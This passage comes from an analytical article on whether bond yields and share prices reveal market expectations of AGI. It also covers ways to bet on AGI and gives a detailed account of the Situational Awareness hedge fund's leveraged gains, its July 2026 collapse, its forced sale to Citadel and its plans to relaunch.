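Households in the model initially save around 80% of output, which Maresca concedes is extreme. Nothing like this is visible in the market, where two-year inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.81% on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai. Maresca's two models predict anything from slightly lower bond yields to one-year rates of 16%, depending largely on who receives the gains. This range is a good reason not to infer a precise probability of AGI from any one interest rate.

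### Why real yields have risen anyway

The 30-year real yield rose from 2.75% at the end of March 2026 to about 3% in August and 3.31% in December. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that real yields made up most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and September, so the rise was not just compensation for higher inflation.

Inflation can still be part of the cause, because real yields go up if investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight it by raising interest rates faster than prices rise. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* described this worry in September. On 4 December, analysts still expected the Fed to raise rates the following week, even though employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to RYT9's *บอนด์ยีลด์ร่วง หลังสหรัฐเผยจ้างงานวูบในเดือนพ.ย* (2026), a Thai news report. Bonds have slumped outside the United States too. National Mortgage News'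 *Global bond slump sends long-term borrowing costs to highest in decades* (2026) attributes the global slump to fears that lasting geopolitical turmoil will disrupt supplies and push up prices in many countries.

Government deficits add to the supply of bonds, and investors now see US debt as less safe than they used to. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that the premium they paid for its safety has shrunk, and that Treasuries now fall in price on bad news about the budget. When real yields rise for this reason, the increase compensates investors for risk and doesn't indicate that people expect to be richer.

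AI companies now borrow enough to matter to this market. In the first three quarters of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued about $160 billion of dollar debt, equal to a fifth of what the US Treasury raised in 10-, 20- and 30-year bonds. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports these figures from a study by AMRO, an economic research office serving East and Southeast Asia. AMRO also examined 14 bond deals between January 2023 and October 2026. On the days the companies announced them, the ten-year real yield rose about 0.031 percentage points more than on other days.

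Some of the pressure on long-term rates comes from interest-rate swaps rather than bond sales. In these swaps, a company that has borrowed at a floating rate exchanges its floating payments for fixed ones. The other party takes on the same interest-rate risk as the buyer of a long-term bond. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reports an estimate that such swaps added the equivalent of $50 billion in ten-year bonds in one quarter. At the time, the Treasury was selling $540 billion of ten-year notes a year.

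If all 14 of AMRO's daily rises had lasted, they would add up to about 0.43 percentage points. The ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.93% in December 2026, so AI borrowing would explain about a third of the increase. That estimate could be too high, because some of the rises may have faded, or too low, because investors often anticipate large deals. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* concludes that the technology companies are adding to the pressure on long-term yields rather than causing it, which is consistent with this estimate.

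Rates that rise because of data centers are a different kind of evidence from rates that rise because people expect abundance or extinction. A company borrows to build a data center if it expects customers to pay for the computing power, even if neither it nor its lenders think the economy will grow by 30% a year. The effect on rates should fade when construction slows. People who expect abundance or extinction save less, which raises real rates even if AI companies borrow nothing.

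The AMRO results look much more like the effect of borrowing. On announcement days, the extra return that investors demand for holding long-term bonds rose, but the short-term rates they expect in future barely changed. Expectations of explosive growth should have raised them. The spending is still some evidence of what companies believe. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter in which the scale of AI investment, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected economic growth, though with great uncertainty.

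Christensen and Rudebusch tried to explain the earlier part of the rise. Their estimates of the natural rate rose by 1.16 points on average from their lows in 2020 and 2021 to September 2025. Federal budget news on 52 dates accounts for about a fifth of that. AI releases lowered the natural rate by 0.28 points, and it also fell around the Fed's meetings, so most of the rise remains unexplained. Because the natural rate seems to have risen in many countries, they suspect global causes such as weaker trade and capital flows. Their data stop before the 2026 rise, and their three-day windows around model releases would miss anything investors learned about AI from earnings reports or bond deals.

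If AI caused the entire 1.7-point rise in the 30-year real rate since 2022, the 2023 model would imply that the market is pricing in a chance of just under 30% that transformative AI arrives within about 20 years. But the same model predicts a rate of 2.8% without AI, and today's rate is only half a point above that, which would imply a chance of about 10%. Both figures attribute to AI the effects of deficits, expected Fed rate rises and ordinary corporate borrowing, so they are better read as generous estimates than as what investors believe.

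Bond yields still provide little support for very short timelines, since a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 raised yields by 6.5 percentage points in the 2023 model. The two-year real yield is even harder to reconcile with an expectation of imminent extinction, because a lender who saw a 10% chance of extinction each year would want about 11 percentage points more in interest.

### What share prices can add

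Andrews and Farboodi also looked at the S&P 500 and at Nvidia, whose chips several of the labs use. Apart from brief movements early in the window, neither moved unusually around model releases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the effect of a small fall in required returns would be very hard to detect in share prices. By the dividend formula, a $100 share with 3% dividend growth and a required return of 7% gains only about $2.60 if the required return falls by 0.1 percentage points. Shares move that much in an ordinary week, and lower growth expectations would cancel part of the gain.

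*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which investors buy AI shares as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI, the hedge that Aschenbrenner's friend joked about, and so pay more than the expected profits justify. AI agents wrote the paper, apart from the preface, to a specification by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. In Maresca's 2026 model, by contrast, investors demand a much higher return on shares, which would make them cheap relative to their future dividends. So if AI shares are expensive, investors may expect large profits or fear for their jobs, and if the shares are cheap, investors may doubt AI or demand a high return for owning it.

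Share prices are better evidence of which companies investors expect to gain at the expense of others. If shares in chip makers rose while shares in firms that sell office work fell, for example, investors would probably be expecting automation, since a general change in interest rates would be unlikely to cause that pattern. But the same pattern could appear in an economy growing at 3% a year or at 30%, because it depends on how the two kinds of company divide revenue.

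## Betting on AGI: the trades, the Situational Awareness fund and the risks

People who bet on AGI argue that the bet is cheap because market prices barely reflect the chance of AGI. The main ways to bet are to short long-term government bonds, to borrow at today's rates and spend or donate the money, and to own shares in companies that sell what AI needs.

### Shorting bonds and borrowing

A bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. The 30-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and has since passed 3%. If an inflation-linked bond has a duration of 20, a rise of 1.4 points cuts its price by about 20 × 1.4, or 28%. This rule overstates the loss when yields rise a lot. For a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years, the exact fall is 1 − (1.016/1.03)^20, or about 24%.

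The short seller doesn't keep all of that. Over four years the bond's price rises as it gets closer to repayment, and the short seller owes the bond's lender the inflation adjustment, but the cash from the original sale earns interest. With inflation of 3% a year and interest of 4%, the profit is about $20 for every $100 of bonds shorted, minus fees. That is a decent result, but most of it probably came from deficits, expected Fed rate rises and corporate borrowing, so a short seller who was betting on AGI was mostly lucky.

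The trade would pay far more if investors came to expect AGI soon. In the 2023 model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 adds 6.5 percentage points to the yield, which would cut the price of the 20-year bond by about 71%. If the yield instead fell to 0.2%, the short seller would lose about 32%. The second case is plausible, since yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models.

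Borrowing to spend or donate doesn't depend on other investors changing their minds. Suppose someone who sees a 30% chance that AGI will make money irrelevant within ten years, through abundance or extinction, borrows $50,000 at 7%. After ten years they will owe about $98,000. Allowing for the 30% chance that the debt won't matter, the expected burden is about $69,000, as if the interest rate were 3.3%. That may be a good price for funding AI safety research now. But in the other 70% of cases, the borrower owes the full $98,000 without an AGI boom to help repay it.

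### Owning AI companies

Shulman and Aschenbrenner both chose shares. Aschenbrenner's fund looked for inputs that AI developers would run short of. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, described the fund as betting on electricity and computing capacity rather than on the companies that build AI models. The fund's largest disclosed holding at the time was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. It also held CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and Bitcoin miners such as Cipher Mining, which can convert their energy-intensive sites to AI work.

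A company that sells a scarce product earns high profits only while the product stays scarce. If AI developers slow their orders for a year, or rivals build more factories, its shares can collapse even though AI keeps improving. Tykocinski, who helps run the investment firm Maverick Capital's public funds and is optimistic about AI, gave a similar warning in June about the risk of an "air pocket" between the building of AI infrastructure and the productivity gains that should pay for it (Fortune, 2026).

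### Mission hedging

Donors who want to reduce the risks of AI have an extra reason to own AI shares. Mission hedging means holding assets that pay off when a donor's money is most needed. If AI advances quickly, the shares go up just as safety work becomes urgent.

Suppose a foundation sees a 30% chance that AI comes fast, and thinks a dollar spent on safety does three times as much good in that case. Suppose also that AI shares will triple if AI comes fast and halve if it doesn't, while an index fund will gain 30% either way. A dollar in AI shares becomes $1.25 on average, slightly less than the $1.30 from the index fund. But if the foundation weights each dollar by the good it does, AI shares score 3.05 (0.3 × 3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.5) and the index fund scores 2.08 (0.3 × 1.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1.3).

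The argument depends on money doing more good if AI comes fast. In this example the foundation should prefer AI shares as long as a dollar does at least 1.1 times as much good in the fast case. It might do less than that, because safety researchers could be short of time rather than money, and newly rich employees of AI companies might donate enough that an extra dollar does little. Money spent today could also train researchers who need years to become useful.

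Some critics object that such investors speed up the technology they worry about. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that "at the level of Leopold's fund, you're meaningfully providing capital". The objection is stronger when investors buy new shares in a private AI lab, because the lab receives the cash, than when they buy existing shares in a giant chip maker from another investor. A mission hedge is useful only if the money is still there when AI arrives, so it is poorly suited to borrowed money.

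### How leverage can ruin a correct bet

Suppose an investor has $100, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares, for a leverage of four. If the shares rise by 20%, the investor gains $80. If they fall by 25%, they are worth $300, which is what the investor owes, so the original $100 is gone. The shares then need to rise by a third to get back to $400. An investor who bought without borrowing can hold the shares until they recover, but the leveraged investor has no money left to do so.

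Lenders step in before that point. Suppose the bank requires the investor's own money to make up at least 20% of the position. After a 10% fall, the shares are worth $360 and the investor's stake is $60, or about 17%. The bank makes a margin call, and an investor without spare cash has to sell $60 of shares to repay part of the loan. If prices then recover completely, the investor ends up with $93 rather than $100, because they own fewer shares during the recovery. When the positions are large, the selling pushes prices down and triggers the next margin call.

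The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets, gives a sense of how much leverage a strong belief can justify. It sets leverage at the expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing, divided by the square of volatility, the size of a typical yearly swing. If AI shares have a volatility of 50% and an investor expects them to beat the cost of borrowing by 30% a year, the rule gives leverage of 0.30/0.25, or 1.2. Leverage of four makes sense only for someone who expects an extra 100% a year. Aschenbrenner, who had told Patel that pricing in AGI could return a hundredfold, may have expected about that much. But if the extra return turned out to be 30%, an investor with leverage of four would lose more than half the money in a typical year.

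### The fund's rise, 2024 to June 2026

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and launched the fund of the same name alongside it, with Shulman as director of research. He argued that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power, so they would buy enormous numbers of chips and build data centers and power plants to run them. The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called* puts the fund's starting capital at about $225 million and lists the trading firm Jane Street among the backers.

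The fund's early results were good. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many investors sold AI shares because they thought cheap models would need fewer chips. Graham Duncan, an investor in the fund and adviser to it, told Fortune that Aschenbrenner and Shulman had already been following DeepSeek and bought while others sold. The fund also disclosed about $459 million of call options on Intel, which pay off when the share price rises. Intel's shares then climbed after the US government and Nvidia invested in the company. The DeepSeek trade looks like skill, but the Intel trade is harder to credit to a theory of AGI because it paid off thanks to a government decision.

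In February 2026 the fund disclosed about $5.5 billion of US holdings. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) counted $13.68 billion in the fund's next filing, in May, including $8.46 billion in put options on nearly all the major AI chip companies. These seemed to show a change of direction, because a put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price and gains value when the share falls. The apparent growth came from counting the options at their notional value, which is the value of the shares they cover and much more than the options themselves cost. Without them, the total was about $5.2 billion, slightly less than in February.

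Aschenbrenner could have held the puts while still believing in AI. They could protect other holdings against a general slump in chip shares, or pay off if he was right that power would become scarcer than chips. Filings of this kind leave out short positions and foreign shares, and show holdings on a single day, here 31 March.

The fund's reported returns were extraordinary on the way up:

| Period | Reported return |
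|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 47% |
| January to May 2026 | about 270% |
| January to June 2026 | 439% |
| July 2026 | −67% |
| July to September 2026 | −65% |
| January to September 2026 | 88.5% |

The figures for May and June imply that the fund gained about 46% in June. John Cassidy wrote in *The New Yorker*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the fund was by then up more than 1,000% since its launch.

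### The losses of July 2026

On Friday 24 July, Aschenbrenner told investors about the 439% return and invited them to add money by 1 August, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. AI shares were already falling because investors doubted that the spending on data centers would pay off. Chip shares had their worst month since 2002, and the memory maker Sandisk lost 56% in little more than a month. The fund had also shorted software companies such as Adobe, and their shares rose, so it was losing money on both its long and short positions.

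Drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that rival traders worked out what the fund owned and shorted those holdings, expecting that the fund would have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to raise cash, and prices fell further. Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run, though the run was by lenders rather than the fund's own investors, many of whom could not withdraw before September (张, *“AI股神”致信投资者*).

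By Wednesday 29 July the fund was trying to sell part of its stake in Anthropic overnight. Anthropic must approve any transfer of its privately held shares, so the fund could approach only firms that already owned some. Dina (2026) reported in *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* that the fund offered a 20% discount and gave them 12 hours. Despite that headline, the sale fell through. 张 reported in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉* that a group led by Greenoaks and Sequoia had agreed to pay $3.5 billion, but that the fund withdrew on Thursday morning.

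By then it had another buyer, the hedge fund Citadel, which took over about $16 billion of public positions in under 36 hours. Citadel paid more than 10% below market prices, a discount worth at least $1.6 billion. Aschenbrenner used the money to repay his lenders. Some of the shares recovered soon after the sale. According to *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader*, in the personal newsletter bitfinance, many of them rose 15 to 25% within hours, but that figure needs better evidence.

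Reports differ on how big the fund had been. The *Financial Times* reported more than $20 billion and CNBC as much as $45 billion, and one of these figures may include borrowed money. If investors added and withdrew little during July, a 67% loss that left about $10 billion implies that the fund started the month with about $30 billion of its own capital.

The reported leverage is just as uncertain. Roytburg describes the fund as "leveraged three to four times" and also as borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, which would make its positions four to five times its capital. On $30 billion of capital, that would mean positions of $120 billion or more, and a 25% fall in their value would have wiped out the fund. More plausibly, only some positions were leveraged that highly. The $10 billion that remained was mostly in private companies, so the fund probably lost most of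 the capital behind its public portfolio.

### Since the sale

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund made a $400 million investment within days. The fund returned to public markets in September, and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists its holdings at the end of that month. The largest was a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. The fund also owned shares in Bitcoin miners and call options on Sandisk and Bloom Energy.

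AI shares then slumped again. In October SharonAI fell by 58%, the miner IREN by 41% and the computing company Nebius by 35%. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it still owned these shares. If it kept all its SharonAI shares through October and a further 11% fall in November, it lost about $275 million. That is a large loss on one investment, but less than 3% of a $10 billion fund. The fund had no loans, so no bank could force it to sell.

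After the July losses, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund would not borrow from banks again. By November he was discussing a return to leverage and a new fundraising round in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which cites the *Financial Times*. One of the banks he approached, Jefferies, had earlier refused to work with the fund because of concerns about its hedging. The fund now has about 30 employees, up from eight in June, and is looking for a chief risk officer. Its stake in Anthropic is worth an estimated $5 billion, about half of the fund's money.

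In a letter to investors dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner set a firmer limit on risk: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund has stopped borrowing and shorting and is taking no new money for now, but that Aschenbrenner expects to short again and may borrow again at lower levels. He had already told Patel in 2024 that avoiding ruin was his top priority, so investors have reason to judge him by the fund's positions rather than its stated principles.

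### What the episode tests

Other funds that owned AI shares also lost money in July but did not come close to collapse. The technology fund Whale Rock lost 21.7% and Altimeter's AI fund lost 11%, according to 钛媒体's *对冲基金巨头7月遭受重创，AI股票大跌带来冲击*. Three times Whale Rock's loss would be about 65%. The comparison is rough because the funds owned different shares, but it suggests that Aschenbrenner's losses came more from the size of his positions than from his optimism about AI.

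Investors' returns depended heavily on when they joined. Someone who invested at the launch had about 11 times their original stake by June and nearly four times that stake at the end of September. Someone who joined on 1 July lost 65% in three months. The fund grew from $225 million to tens of billions, far more than its returns could explain, so most of the money was invested late and earned much lower returns than the headline figures.

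The record also shows that a belief in short timelines is little help in choosing which shares to buy. Aschenbrenner told Patel in 2024 that Nvidia would be the first to gain, and he now expects it to lose its advantage over competitors. He held puts on chip companies in March, yet falling chip shares nearly destroyed the fund in July. Puts should gain when shares fall, so he had probably sold most of them by then or owned too few to offset the losses.

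Critics had worried about inexperience from the start. A former OpenAI colleague told Fortune in 2025 that he would not invest with someone so young without "really strong governance in place". By the summer of 2026, the fund had four people investing tens of billions of dollars. Cassidy sees the fund's troubles as a sign that an AI bubble, fed by borrowed money, may be turning from mania into distress. He also doubts that American AI companies can keep charging high prices as competition grows.

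The Decoder faults the fund's leverage but defends its thesis, because the construction boom that Aschenbrenner predicted is happening. He also spotted several shortages that Wall Street had missed, and his first investors are still well ahead. This is a fair defense of his judgment about AI companies, but the fund made its 439% return with borrowed money, so the return is partly a reward for taking a risk that nearly ruined the fund a month later.

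These results are weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a shortage of memory chips and electricity was enough to produce the gains. The July losses did not result from a slowdown in AI either. METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that, by October, the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, according to 晓静 (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*.

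In his November letter, Aschenbrenner forecasts that the leading AI labs will have combined yearly revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and that superintelligence will arrive in 2028. Whether these forecasts come true will be a more direct test of his timelines than his returns are.
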